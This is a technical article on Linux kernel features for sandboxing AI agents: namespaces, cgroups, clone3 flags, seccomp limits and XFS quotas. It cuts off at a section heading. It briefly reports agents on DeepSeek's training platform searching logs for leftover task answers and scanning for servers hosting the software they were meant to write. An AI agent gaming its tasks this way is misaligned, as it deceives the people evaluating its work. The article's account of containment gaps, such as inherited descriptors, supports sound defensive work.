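# Linux kernel features behind agent sandboxes: clone3, PID, mount and network namespaces, and XFS project quotas

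## What does an agent sandbox need from the Linux kernel?

An agent sandbox is a confined environment in which an AI agent runs commands and code that nobody has checked. Engineers build one by combining several features of the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls programs' access to the hardware, because Linux has no single sandbox feature. Namespaces give a group of running programs its own view of the machine, control groups limit the group's memory and processor time, and disk quotas limit its storage. Docker and other container software use the same features.

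An agent here is a language model connected to tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the developer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request for an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the output, and the model writes the next request. One of the usual tools is a shell, which runs a line of text as a command. The shell therefore runs text that the model generated as code, often without a person reading it first. The paper compares this setup to an operating system, with the model as the user, an actor whose requests the system has to check because it cannot trust them.

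Written instructions to the model are a poor substitute for that check. Pirch and colleagues point out that later text in the model's context can override them. In all four agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over the input code could also reach the file check. UT Austin's lecture slides *Sandbox mechanics* describe a similar weakness in tools such as conda, which give a project its own set of installed programs but don't stop a program from writing outside the directory meant for it. The limits have to be enforced in a layer that the command cannot rewrite, which on Linux is the kernel.

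### What a command could do

A process is a running program together with its memory and its open files and network connections. It can compute freely within its own memory, but it cannot directly access the disk, the network card or another process. To use any of these, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file, send data or start another process. The kernel checks the request and either carries it out or returns an error.

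When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number the process uses to refer to the open file in later calls. Network connections get descriptors too. The kernel checks permission mainly when the process opens the file, and the descriptor keeps working even if the file's path later disappears. New processes normally inherit their parent's descriptors, so a sandbox that starts with a descriptor for an outside file can use that file even though no path inside the sandbox leads to it.

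Now suppose that an agent runs shell commands on a developer's machine, under the developer's own account and with no sandbox. A hostile command might come from the model itself, or from a web page or file whose text the model took for an instruction. Plain carelessness is enough for much of the damage. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe mishaps on the platform where the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents, which runs over 380,000 sandboxes at once, and several of their cases appear in this list of what a command could do:

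- Read secrets. Agents often need passwords and API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services), and a command under the same account can open the files that hold them. DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's own logs for leftover answers to their tasks.
- Kill other processes or tamper with them. A process may send a signal, including one that kills, to any process that runs under the same account.
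- Reach the network, to send secrets out or to fetch code. Some of DeepSeek's agents scanned for servers from which they could download existing versions of the software that their task was to write.
- Fill the disk. One agent ran `yes`, a small program that prints the same line forever. The platform was recording all output, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes.
- Exhaust memory, processor time or the supply of process numbers. The classic case is a fork bomb, a program that does nothing except start copies of itself.
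- Crash the kernel, or take control of it. One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text. The search wandered into special files through which the kernel publishes its own bookkeeping, set off a bug there and brought the kernel down.

### Root and capabilities

The oldest defence is the user account. Every process has a numeric user ID, which the kernel compares with the owner and permissions of whatever the process tries to access. User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator, and on traditional Unix systems the kernel skips these permission checks for any process with that ID.

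Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into separate privileges called capabilities, which a process can hold individually. Of those listed in the Linux man page *capabilities(7)*, `CAP_KILL` lets a process send signals to anyone's processes, `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets it ignore file permissions, `CAP_NET_ADMIN` lets it configure network interfaces and firewalls, and `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` lets it trace other processes and read their memory. `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` lets it override disk quota limits, among many other things. The division is uneven. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many operations, including mounting filesystems and creating most types of namespace, that *capabilities(7)* warns kernel developers against adding more and says it could plausibly be called "the new root".

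A separate account without capabilities helps against some of the threats. Its processes cannot kill the developer's programs or open the developer's private files, but they can still read any file that all users can read, connect to the network, fill the disk and use up memory. Agents also often have to install software, and package managers usually need to run as root. In the sample session that Huang and colleagues print for their platform, the sandbox's initial user is root. A builder therefore wants a process that is root for installing packages and an ordinary user for everything else.

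### Hiding a resource and limiting its amount

A namespace is a kernel object that gives a group of processes its own copy or view of one kind of system resource. Only processes in the namespace can see changes to that resource. The Linux man page *namespaces(7)* lists eight kinds of namespace. The table shows the flag a program uses to request a new namespace of each kind.

| Namespace | Flag | What each namespace has of its own |
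|---|---|---|
| Cgroup | `CLONE_NEWCGROUP` | The apparent top of the control group tree |
| IPC | `CLONE_NEWIPC` | Message queues and other System V channels between processes |
| Network | `CLONE_NEWNET` | Network devices, protocol stacks and ports |
| Mount | `CLONE_NEWNS` | Mount points, that is, which filesystem appears where |
| PID | `CLONE_NEWPID` | Process IDs |
| Time | `CLONE_NEWTIME` | The clocks that count from boot or another fixed start |
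| User | `CLONE_NEWUSER` | User and group IDs |
| UTS | `CLONE_NEWUTS` | Hostname and NIS domain name |

A new process starts in its parent's namespaces unless its creator asks for new ones. The kernel lists a process's namespaces under `/proc/<pid>/ns`, with one entry per type. Two processes share a namespace exactly when their entries for that type resolve to the same device and inode numbers. The supervisor, the trusted program that creates, watches and removes the sandbox, can use these entries to confirm that an agent is in the intended namespaces. The kernel normally removes a namespace once it has no processes left, but an open file descriptor for the namespace keeps it alive.

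The slides from UT Austin show the effect with a shell started in new PID, mount and network namespaces. The shell is process 1 in its own process list, and its only network interface is a loopback device that is switched off. An attempt to kill process 4242, which exists on the host (the machine whose kernel runs the sandbox, and everything on it outside the sandbox), fails with "No such process". The kernel looks for 4242 among the process numbers in the shell's PID namespace and finds nothing, so it never checks permissions.

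Hiding does nothing about amounts. A process alone in eight new namespaces can still allocate all the memory in the machine, and the host's other programs will suffer for it. For that Linux has the control group, or cgroup, a set of processes whose memory, processor time and process count the kernel measures and limits. As Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, explains, cgroups form a tree and every process belongs to exactly one of them. A child process starts in the cgroup of its parent, so a program does not get out from under a limit by starting copies of itself. A limit set near the top of the tree also binds everything below, whatever the groups further down have set for themselves. (The cgroup namespace in the table is a different thing. It only changes which part of this tree a process can see, and it limits nothing.)

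A supervisor sets the limits by writing numbers to files. For a single job that grades a student's program, the UT Austin slides propose three:

- `memory.max` at 1,073,741,824 bytes, or 1 GiB. If the group reaches that figure and the kernel cannot reclaim enough, it invokes the out-of-memory killer, which ends processes inside the group and leaves those outside alone.
- `cpu.max` at "100000 100000", which permits 100,000 microseconds of processor time in every period of 100,000 microseconds, the equivalent of one processor working without pause.
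- `pids.max` at 128, which stops a fork bomb at the 128th process.

The accounting has gaps. Heo describes memory tracking as "not completely water-tight", though it covers the major uses, including cached file data, kernel data structures and the buffers of TCP connections. A job that sleeps for an hour uses almost no processor time, so the supervisor also needs a deadline based on elapsed time.

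Cgroups can limit how fast a group of processes reads and writes, but not how much data it leaves on disk. The filesystem has to enforce that limit, because the data may remain long after the process that wrote it has ended. XFS, one of the main Linux filesystems, can tag each file with a project ID and count the file's size toward that project's total, regardless of who owns the file. A project quota limits this total, and a supervisor can give each sandbox its own project and quota.

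### User namespaces: root inside, ordinary user outside

The user namespace is what allows an agent to be root without ruling the machine. It maps user IDs inside the namespace to different ones outside and limits where privileges apply. The supervisor defines the mapping by writing lines of three numbers to a file, `/proc/<pid>/uid_map`. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, the numbers are the first ID inside, the first ID outside and the length of the range. Take this line:

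`0 100000 65536`

User IDs 0 to 65535 in the sandbox map to 100000 to 165535 on the host. Root in the sandbox, ID 0, is therefore user 100000 on the host, an account with no special rights, and user 1000 is user 101000. A second file, `gid_map`, does the same for group IDs.

The kernel uses the outside numbers to check file permissions. If root in the sandbox creates a file, the disk records 100000 as the owner, which the kernel translates back to 0 for a listing inside the sandbox. Suppose the supervisor mistakenly leaves the host's password file within reach, and that file belongs to the real root and is unreadable to other users. If the sandbox's root tries to read it, the kernel returns an error because user 100000 does not match owner 0. The sandbox's `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` does not help, because inside a user namespace that capability works only on files whose owner and group are both mapped.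 The real root is not mapped, so a listing inside the sandbox shows the file's owner as 65534, the stand-in for any unmapped ID. Files that everyone may read remain readable, however, so the sandbox still needs a mount namespace that leaves out host files.

By the same rule, two sandboxes should not share a user ID map. If both use the range from 100000, their root users are the same user on the host, and a process in either sandbox could open the other's files if it had a path to them. Starting the second sandbox's range at 165536 gives the two sandboxes different user IDs on the host.

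Since Linux 3.8, an ordinary user has been able to create a user namespace without any privilege, which makes sandboxes easier to build but also opens more kernel code to unprivileged programs. Writing the large map above still requires `CAP_SETUID` in the parent user namespace, because an unprivileged process may map only its own ID, as a single line. The maps should be written before the new process loads another program, because the kernel recalculates capabilities during the load and a process that is not yet root loses them. The example program in the Linux man-pages therefore makes the new process wait on a pipe until its parent has written the maps, then lets it run the requested command.

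The first process in a new user namespace starts with every capability, but those capabilities apply only to resources that belong to that user namespace or its descendants. When a process creates any other kind of namespace, the kernel permanently records that process's user namespace as the owner. For example, when root in the sandbox tries to change the hostname, the kernel checks whether the process holds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace that owns its UTS namespace. If the sandbox's user namespace is the owner, the change succeeds and affects only the sandbox. If the sandbox still uses the host's UTS namespace, the call fails.

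When a program requests several new namespaces in one call, including a user namespace, the kernel creates the user namespace first and makes it the owner of the others. If a supervisor instead creates the network namespace beforehand, under the host's user namespace, root in the sandbox can use the network but cannot reconfigure it.

Some resources belong to no namespace. Setting the system date and time, loading a kernel module, creating a device and mounting a filesystem from a disk all require privilege in the initial user namespace, which exists from boot. Root in the sandbox can mount a few harmless filesystem types, such as an in-memory filesystem, and can make an existing directory appear in a second place.

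### Threats and features

Each feature covers only part of the list of threats, which is why a sandbox needs several at once.

| What a command could do | Feature that answers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read keys, logs and other host files | Mount namespace, with a user namespace behind it | Host files have no path inside; for any left in reach, the sandbox has an ordinary user's rights |
| Kill or inspect outside processes | PID namespace, with a user namespace behind it | Outside processes have no number inside |
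| Send data out or fetch code | Network namespace | No connection exists until the supervisor provides one |
| Fill the disk | XFS project quota | Writes beyond the limit fail |
| Exhaust memory, processor time or process numbers | Cgroup | The kernel kills, slows or refuses new processes at the limit |
| Use root's powers on the host | User namespace | Capabilities count only over what the sandbox owns |
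| Crash the kernel or take control of it | No complete answer | A seccomp filter, which restricts the system calls a process may make, reduces the exposure |

The answers in the table don't cover anything the supervisor itself passes into the sandbox. The UT Austin slides advise treating every directory and socket (an endpoint for communication between programs) that crosses the boundary as a grant of power. For example, a process that can reach Docker's control socket can ask Docker to start new programs at the host level, and no namespace around the process prevents that. The slides recommend providing a narrow interface to the supervisor instead of the Docker socket, and an empty home directory instead of the developer's real one, which contains keys.

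All of these features assume that every sandbox on a host shares one kernel, and the last row of the table follows from that. Namespaces, cgroups and quotas are records that the kernel keeps and consults, and each system call from a sandbox runs the same kernel code that serves the host and all the other sandboxes. When the careless search on DeepSeek's platform crashed a kernel, every sandbox on that kernel went down too. A bug that gave the caller control of the kernel would be worse, since the caller could then change the records. A virtual machine avoids this particular dependence by running its own kernel, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

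## How does clone3 start a process in its own namespaces?

Five Linux system calls matter most for starting a process or changing its namespaces. The oldest, `fork`, makes a near-copy of the calling process. Parent and child both continue from the point of the call, but `fork` returns 0 in the child and the child's process ID (PID) in the parent. The child then usually calls `execve`, which replaces its program with another. A shell typically runs commands this way, and each command stays in the shell's namespaces.

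| Call | Starts a process? | Effect on namespaces |
|---|---|---|
| `fork` | Yes | The child shares all of its parent's |
| `clone` | Yes | The child gets a new one of each kind that the flags name |
| `clone3` | Yes | As `clone`, with options that `clone` has no room for |
| `unshare` | No | The caller moves into new ones, except that only its later children enter a new PID namespace |
| `setns` | No | The caller joins an existing one through a file descriptor, with the same exception |

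`clone` and `clone3` can create a child process in new namespaces in one step. A supervisor usually shouldn't call `unshare` on itself, because it would lose its own view of the host. It could instead fork a child that calls `unshare`, but that child would have to fork again to get a process inside the new PID namespace. `setns` can add another process to a sandbox that is already running.

### Why clone ran out of room

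`clone` takes its options as a 32-bit number with one bit, or flag, for each option. The lowest eight bits hold the number of the signal that the kernel sends to the parent when the child ends, which leaves 24 for options. To fit more options into these, kernel developers reused the bits of abandoned ones. According to the Linux man-pages' *clone(2)* (2025), `CLONE_NEWCGROUP` uses the old `CLONE_STOPPED` bit, and `CLONE_PIDFD` has used the old `CLONE_PID` bit since Linux 5.2.

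`CLONE_PIDFD` used the last free flag bit in `clone`. Other developers were then preparing the time namespace, which also needed a flag, so the kernel developers Christian Brauner and Jann Horn proposed a new call. Their early Linux kernel commit message, *fork: add clone3*, rejects more ambitious designs that would have merged `fork` and `execve` into one operation, and aims to keep the call "as dumb as possible". This draft passed the flags in five processor registers, 160 bits in all, so that security filters could still read them. The `clone3` released in Linux 5.3 in 2019 instead takes its flags and nearly all its other arguments from memory, where those filters can't read them, and sandbox developers have been working around that decision since.

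The released call takes two arguments, the address of a structure named `clone_args` and the structure's size in bytes. Kerrisk's first draft of the manual text, *For review* (2019), shows a structure of eight 64-bit fields, which take up 64 bytes. Linux 5.5 added two fields and Linux 5.7 added one more, bringing the total to 88 bytes.

The size argument lets programs and kernels of different ages work together. If an old program passes 64 bytes to a new kernel, the kernel treats the missing fields as zero, which means "not used". If a new program passes 88 bytes to a kernel that supports only 64, the kernel checks the extra 24 bytes. If they are all zero, the program is not using any newer features, and the call proceeds. Otherwise the kernel returns the error `E2BIG` to show that it does not support the request. The old `clone` silently ignored some obsolete bits, so a program could run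 as if it had an option that the kernel had never applied.

### The fields that matter to a sandbox

The 64-bit `flags` field holds the namespace flags and most other options. Newer options such as `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP` use the upper 32 bits, which `clone` cannot set. Unlike in `clone`, the termination signal has its own field, `exit_signal`. Supervisors normally set it to `SIGCHLD`, which the ordinary waiting functions require by default. If the field is zero, the kernel sends no signal.

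The `pidfd` field holds the address of an integer in the supervisor's memory. If the flags include `CLONE_PIDFD`, the kernel stores a pidfd there, a file descriptor that refers only to the new process, even if the kernel later reuses its PID. For example, suppose an agent runs as process 4242 and exits. After one part of the supervisor collects its exit status, the kernel can give 4242 to a database server. If another part of the supervisor then tries to kill the agent by PID, the signal goes to the database server, whereas an attempt through the pidfd fails harmlessly because the agent no longer exists.

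A supervisor can also wait on a pidfd for the process to end, just as it waits for data on a network connection. Brauner changed the kernel in 2025 so that the supervisor can read the exit status through the pidfd even after another part of the program has collected it, according to the Linux kernel's commit log for *pidfd.h*, branch v7.1.1 (2026).

`set_tid` lets the caller choose the new process's PID instead of letting the kernel assign the next free one. A process has a PID in its own PID namespace and another in each namespace above it, so the field points to an array of PIDs, with the innermost first. In the manual's example, the array 7, 42, 31496 creates a process with PID 7 in its own namespace, 42 in the one above and 31496 in the outermost. The main use is restoring a program from a saved copy, since the program may have stored its own PID or those of its children. The caller needs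 `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` or the narrower `CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE` in the user namespaces that own those PID namespaces. A supervisor starting a fresh sandbox leaves the field empty, since the first process in a new PID namespace must have PID 1 anyway.

The `cgroup` field holds a file descriptor for a directory in the control group (cgroup) tree. With `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP`, the child starts in that group rather than in its parent's. The flag works only with cgroups version 2, which Heo describes.

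### A call that creates four namespaces

The C library glibc has no function for `clone3`, so programs call it with the general-purpose function `syscall`. In this example, the functions with descriptive names, such as `write_id_maps`, stand for the supervisor's own code.

```c
int pidfd = -1;
int cg = open("/sys/fs/cgroup/agents/job17",
              O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC);

struct clone_args args = {
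    .flags = CLONE_NEWUSER | CLONE_NEWPID    /* four new namespaces */
           | CLONE_NEWNS   | CLONE_NEWNET
           | CLONE_PIDFD                     /* store a pidfd below */
           | CLONE_INTO_CGROUP,              /* start in the cgroup below */
    .pidfd       = (uintptr_t)&pidfd,
    .exit_signal = SIGCHLD,
    .cgroup      = cg,
};                                           /* all other fields are 0 */

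long pid = syscall(SYS_clone3, &args, sizeof(args));

if (pid == -1)
    err(1, "clone3");            /* no child exists */

if (pid == 0) {                  /* only the child runs this block */
    wait_for_id_maps();          /* sleep until the parent is done */
    become_root();               /* user 0 here, 100000 on the host */
    set_up_files();              /* build the sandbox's own file tree */
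    execve("/bin/sh", argv, clean_env);
    _exit(127);                  /* reached only if execve fails */
}

write_id_maps(pid);              /* parent: fill in uid_map and gid_map,
                                    then wake the child */
```

The kernel first rejects combinations of flags that make no sense together. It refuses `CLONE_NEWUSER` or `CLONE_NEWNS` together with `CLONE_FS`, for example, because `CLONE_FS` makes parent and child share a root directory, and a change of root by one of them would move the other. Then it builds the child in this order:

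1. It creates the user namespace and gives the child every capability within it.
2. It creates the mount namespace, as a copy of the supervisor's, then the PID namespace, then the network namespace. The new user namespace owns all three.
3. It assigns the child's process numbers, 1 in the new PID namespace and some ordinary number on the host. The host number is the one that `clone3` returns to the supervisor.
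4. It prepares the pidfd.
5. It checks that the target cgroup can accept another process, and places the child there.
6. It lets the child run.

The documentation guarantees only that the kernel creates the user namespace first. The order of the others comes from the current source code, which developers could change. This order matters little to a supervisor, because the call either succeeds completely or fails without leaving a child behind.

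Creating mount, PID and network namespaces requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, but an ordinary user can create a user namespace without any privilege. When one call requests all four, the kernel creates the user namespace first and gives the child `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in it before checking for the capability, so an ordinary user can create them all. Without `CLONE_NEWUSER`, the supervisor would need `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in its own user namespace, which on most hosts means running as root.

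The call can still fail for an ordinary user. The caller's user and group IDs must be mapped in its current user namespace, and its root directory must be the root of its mount namespace. Administrators can also limit the number of namespaces or disable unprivileged user namespaces entirely. To start the process in a chosen cgroup, the supervisor needs permission to write to that cgroup and to its nearest ancestor that also contains the supervisor. If the target cgroup already distributes resources such as memory among its children, the call fails with `EBUSY`, because processes normally belong in cgroups that have no children.

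### Starting under the limits

Before Linux 5.7, a supervisor created the child first and then moved it by writing its PID to a file in the target cgroup. Until the move, the child ran in the supervisor's cgroup, under that cgroup's limits. Any process the child started before the move also began in the supervisor's cgroup and stayed there, because moving a process does not move its children. Memory the child had already used still counted toward the supervisor's cgroup after the move. If the supervisor crashed before moving the child, the child stayed in the supervisor's cgroup.

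Without `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP`, a supervisor can move the child to the right cgroup and make it wait until the move is complete, as the example does for the user ID maps. The child runs only the supervisor's code during that wait, so a hostile command can't exploit the gap. With `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP`, the child starts in the right cgroup and doesn't need to wait for a move. According to the Linux man-pages, this also takes much less work than moving a process afterwards and avoids brief accounting errors.

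The target group can also be frozen, which means the kernel suspends every process in it. The child is then created but does not run until the supervisor thaws the group. This gives the supervisor another way to finish its preparations before the child runs.

### What the child still inherits

New namespaces do not give the child a clean start. It begins as a copy of the supervisor, and several things cross over.

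Each file descriptor the child inherits refers to the same open file as the supervisor's and shares its current position, so reading 100 bytes in the child also moves the supervisor's position. The new network namespace does not cut off inherited connections, because a connection belongs to the namespace in which a program opened it. If the supervisor has a connection to a model provider, the child can keep using it even though its own network has no outside access. `O_CLOEXEC` in the example tells the kernel to close the cgroup descriptor at the `execve`, and the kernel sets the same flag on the pidfd automatically. A supervisor can also close everything above the three standard descriptors with one call to `close_range`. Processes have escaped real containers through a single forgotten descriptor, as a later section describes.

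The memory the child copies includes environment variables, which are named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. They often hold API keys. `execve` discards that memory and gives the new program the environment its caller supplies. In the example, the caller supplies a list named `clean_env` instead of the supervisor's own environment.

The child also inherits the supervisor's working directory. If that is a developer's home directory and the child doesn't change it, relative paths such as `../notes.txt` can still reach the host's files, even after the child has switched to a new root directory. `set_up_files` therefore has to change both the root and the working directory. Because the new mount namespace starts as a copy, all the host's files remain at their usual paths until the child replaces the mount tree. Linux 7.1 added a flag, `CLONE_EMPTY_MNTNS`, that starts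 the namespace with an almost empty tree instead.

### Why seccomp filters cannot read the flags

Once the agent's shell is running, the supervisor usually tries to stop it from creating its own namespaces. A process gains capabilities in a new user namespace that let it reach parts of the kernel ordinary programs never use. The supervisor usually prevents this with a seccomp filter, a small program attached to the process. Before each system call, the kernel gives the filter the call's number and the argument values in the processor's registers.

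A seccomp filter can check the flags passed to `clone` because they are in a register, so it can allow a call that starts a thread and refuse one that includes `CLONE_NEWUSER`. With `clone3`, the flags are in a structure in memory, and the register holds only its address. Since a seccomp filter cannot read memory, it can only block `clone3` entirely or allow it with any flags.

Docker's developers ran into the problem in 2021, after a new version of glibc began trying `clone3` first whenever a program started a thread. If the kernel returned `ENOSYS`, the error for a system call that does not exist, glibc fell back to `clone`, but it treated any other error as fatal. Docker's default filter had no rule for `clone3` and returned `EPERM`, "operation not permitted", so programs in affected containers could not start threads. Gravi and Berrangé (2021), in *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, changed the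 error to `ENOSYS`, so glibc fell back to `clone`, whose flags the filter could check.

Other projects also make `clone3` return `ENOSYS`, as if the kernel lacked the call. Chromium's *Linux sandbox* commit does this because the browser has to prevent its sandboxed processes from starting others. Garbacz (2024), in *Return ENOSYS instead of hard denying clone3*, made the change for a Google sandboxing library and mentions that Firefox had done so as well. Berrangé, in *seccomp*, made it for the machine emulator QEMU and noted that it would need revisiting if Linux ever supported a processor type with `clone3` but no `clone`. For now, programs inside the sandbox lose the newer options, but the supervisor keeps them because it makes its own `clone3` call without such a filter.

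The supervisor cannot safely check the structure for the filter and then let the call resume. Seccomp can pause a call and pass the decision to another process, which can read the caller's memory. But the kernel reads the structure again when the call resumes, and in between, another thread of the sandboxed program can replace harmless flags with forbidden ones. In the discussion *clone3() + seccomp = bad*, alip (2025), a developer of the Syd sandbox, sees only two safe options. The sandbox can return `ENOSYS`, or it can carry out the whole call itself on the program's behalf, which is far more work.

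If seccomp were changed to copy the structure for the filter, differences between versions of the structure would again be a problem. A filter written for the 88-byte version could not interpret a field added after it. The slides *seccomp and pointers*, from the Linux Plumbers Conference, sketch a filter that refuses any call with data beyond the size it was written to handle, but they call the idea "very hand-wavy".

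Two proposals from 2026 take different approaches to the problem. Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp* proposes that the kernel save a copy of an argument when the supervisor inspects it, then use that copy for the call. The mechanism is meant for general use, and his example of a program that needs it is Sandlock, a sandbox for AI agents that runs without root. His first version covers file paths, network addresses, program arguments and simple data buffers, but not the structure that `clone3` reads.

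Salaün's *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock* (2026) would move the check to the place in the kernel that creates the namespace. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself and its children, and the proposal would let the program list the kinds of namespace they may create or join. The check would apply whether a program used `clone`, `clone3` or `unshare`, and wherever the flags were. This looks like the better answer for namespaces, since nothing has to interpret the structure a second time. The proposal was still under review in late July 2026, and the summary of Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026), sent in August, does not list it. Until something like it is available, `ENOSYS` remains the practical choice.

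### Three new flags in 2026

A sandbox should not keep running after its supervisor exits. If the supervisor crashes, the agent keeps running by default, and nothing is left to enforce a deadline or remove the sandbox's files. Brauner added three flags to `clone3` to handle this and related tasks, and described them in his pull request *[GIT PULL 10/12 for v7.1] vfs pidfs* (2026).

`CLONE_AUTOREAP` makes the kernel clean up a child process automatically when it ends. Normally a finished process remains as a "zombie", an entry in the process table that holds its exit status until the parent collects it. If the parent never collects these entries, they slowly fill the table. A program could already ask the kernel to clean up after all its children, but a library that did this would break any other part of the program that was waiting for a child. The new flag applies to one child only, and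 that child's own children do not inherit it. The kernel sends no signal when the child ends, so `exit_signal` has to be zero. A supervisor can still read the exit status through a pidfd.

`CLONE_NNP` sets the child's "no new privileges" mark, which prevents the child from gaining rights by running a setuid program. Setuid programs, such as `sudo`, run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. Previously, a process could set the mark only on itself. With this flag, a parent can set it on the child at creation without setting it on itself.

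With `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL`, the kernel kills the child when the last copy of the pidfd returned by `clone3` is closed. A process's descriptors close when it ends for any reason, so if the supervisor holds the only copy, a supervisor crash also kills the child. If the child is process 1 of its PID namespace, the kernel then kills every other process in the namespace. The flag requires `CLONE_PIDFD`, and it also requires `CLONE_AUTOREAP` because there may be no parent left after a crash to collect the exit status.

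Linux already had a setting that sends a process a signal when its parent dies. The kernel clears this setting when the process changes its credentials in certain ways, as a container runtime must when it gives up its privileges. According to the kernel commit message, this made the setting useless for container runtimes.

The last of the three flags caused an argument, which Corbet (2026) describes in the LWN article *As ye clone(), so shall ye AUTOREAP*. Linux normally does not let an ordinary user kill a program that runs with higher privileges, but Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, noticed that the flag would allow it. A user could start a setuid program, wait until it was halfway through a delicate operation, and close the pidfd. The kernel would kill the program immediately, which might leave a half-written system file that an attacker could exploit. Torvalds said the design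 was "completely broken" if he had understood it correctly.

Brauner replied that he knew he was changing the security model. He wanted a rule without exceptions because a supervisor cannot rely on a kill that the kernel sometimes silently cancels. Jann Horn doubted that the change was that large, since users already had other ways to kill setuid programs, and suggested allowing the flag only together with "no new privileges". Ted Ts'o, another kernel developer, preferred to send gentler signals first so that a program could clean up, and still expected attackers to find holes.

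The patches adopted Horn's suggestion. The fourth version set the "no new privileges" mark automatically. The fifth, *[PATCH v5 0/6] pidfd* (Brauner, 2026), made it a separate flag, `CLONE_NNP`, and required callers of `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL` either to include it or to hold `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in their user namespace. This answers Torvalds's case for ordinary users, because a setuid program started by the marked child gains no extra rights and runs as one of the user's own processes. Agents that need `sudo` inside the sandbox cannot have the mark, so their supervisor must hold `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

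All three flags are in Linux 7.1, which was released on 14 June (sk, 2026, *Linux Kernel 7.1 Final Released*). *The first half of the 7.1 merge window* (Corbet, 2026) reported in April that they had entered the main kernel. To use them in the example above, a supervisor would add the three flags and change `exit_signal` to 0. On an older kernel the call then fails with `EINVAL`, so the supervisor must retry without the flags.

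The supervisor also has to keep track of copies of the pidfd. If it forks a helper after starting the sandbox, the helper inherits a copy. If the supervisor then crashes, the sandbox keeps running for as long as the helper holds that copy open. A pidfd that another program opens for the same process doesn't keep the child alive, because only the descriptor from `clone3` and its copies do that.

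## What does a PID namespace guarantee about the processes inside it?

When the supervisor in the `clone3` example starts the agent's shell, the call returns a PID such as 48213. If the shell asks for its own PID, the kernel returns 1. The shell has both PIDs because a process has one in its own PID namespace and in each one above it, up to the host's.

Suppose the shell runs a test suite, and one of the tests starts a small sandbox of its own. The numbers might look like this, with a dash where a process has no number at all:

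| Process | On the host | In the sandbox | In the nested sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 48190 | – | – |
| Agent's shell | 48213 | 1 | – |
| Test suite | 48220 | 2 | – |
| First process of the nested sandbox | 48231 | 3 | 1 |

According to the *pid_namespaces(7)* man page, PID namespaces can nest up to 32 levels deep. System calls that take or return a PID use the caller's numbering, so to stop the test suite, the supervisor signals 48220 and the shell signals 2. The kernel also translates PIDs sent as credentials over a local socket, but not PIDs that a program has written to a log file. To match the two numberings, an administrator on the host can read the `NSpid` line of `/proc/48213/status`, which lists 48213 and 1.

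### Who can signal or trace whom

A process outside the sandbox has no PID inside it, so sandboxed processes cannot reach it with any system call that identifies its target by PID. These include the calls for sending signals, changing scheduling priority, and tracing, which debuggers use to read and alter another process's memory. If the shell requests the PID of its parent, the supervisor, the kernel returns 0.

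All processes inside the namespace are visible from the host. `ps` on the host lists the shell as PID 48213, and the supervisor can signal or trace it, subject to the usual permission checks. Processes in sibling sandboxes are not visible to each other, because neither namespace is an ancestor of the other.

A process cannot get around this by changing namespaces. With `setns`, it can place its future children only in its own PID namespace or a descendant of it, never in an ancestor. A sandboxed process therefore cannot escape its PID namespace by using a descriptor for the host's that was left open by mistake.

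### Why unshare and setns affect only later children

Programs and libraries store their own PIDs, and many would break if their PID changed while they were running. The kernel therefore fixes a process's PID namespace when it creates the process, and `unshare` and `setns` change the PID namespace only for children the caller creates afterward.

The first child created after `unshare` becomes process 1, and when it exits, the kernel allows no new processes in that namespace. If a supervisor calls `unshare` and then runs `ls` followed by `cat`, `ls` becomes process 1. Once `ls` exits, starting `cat` fails with the misleading error `ENOMEM`, "cannot allocate memory", however much memory is free. The supervisor cannot call `unshare` for another PID namespace either, because a process may do so only once.

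As of Linux 7.1, one process can create a PID namespace and another can join it and start process 1, thanks to the patches from Tikhomirov (2026), in *[PATCH v6 0/5] pid_namespace*. The tests for this are in the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/tools/testing/selftests/pid_namespace, branch v7.1* (2026).

### The duties and protections of process 1

The first process in a PID namespace is process 1 there, and it acts as init does on a whole machine. When a process ends, the kernel makes process 1 the new parent of any children still running, unless a nearer ancestor has registered as a subreaper. Process 1 must then reap these orphans when they end, by collecting their exit statuses, so that they do not remain as zombies.

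A shell running as process 1 usually reaps orphans as part of its normal work, but a Python script or web server often does not. Each orphan left unreaped after it exits remains a zombie, which keeps its PID and counts toward the sandbox's process limit. After enough commands, the sandbox can reach that limit with almost nothing running.

Many supervisors therefore make process 1 a small init program that starts the agent's shell as its child, forwards signals and reaps orphans. This also lets the sandbox outlast a single command. If the shell is process 1, its exit kills every other process in the sandbox, including any development server the agent needs for its next step.

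When another process in the namespace sends process 1 a signal, the kernel delivers it only if process 1 has installed a handler (a function that runs when the signal arrives). No program can install a handler for `SIGKILL`, so `kill -9 1` inside the sandbox does nothing, even for root. `SIGKILL` and `SIGSTOP` sent from an ancestor namespace always take effect.

Other signals from outside affect process 1 only if it has a handler for them. Without a handler, `SIGTERM`, the usual request to stop, ends an ordinary program but has no effect on process 1. A supervisor that tries `SIGTERM` first should set a short deadline and then send `SIGKILL`.

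Root inside the sandbox can also make the `reboot` system call, which ends the sandbox but leaves the host running. The code in *Pid namespaces* (Emelyanov and Bhattiprolu, 2007), the kernel source file for the feature, kills process 1 and sets its exit status to look like a death by `SIGHUP` for a restart or `SIGINT` for a shutdown. The supervisor can tell from that status which one the agent requested.

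### Removing an agent's background jobs

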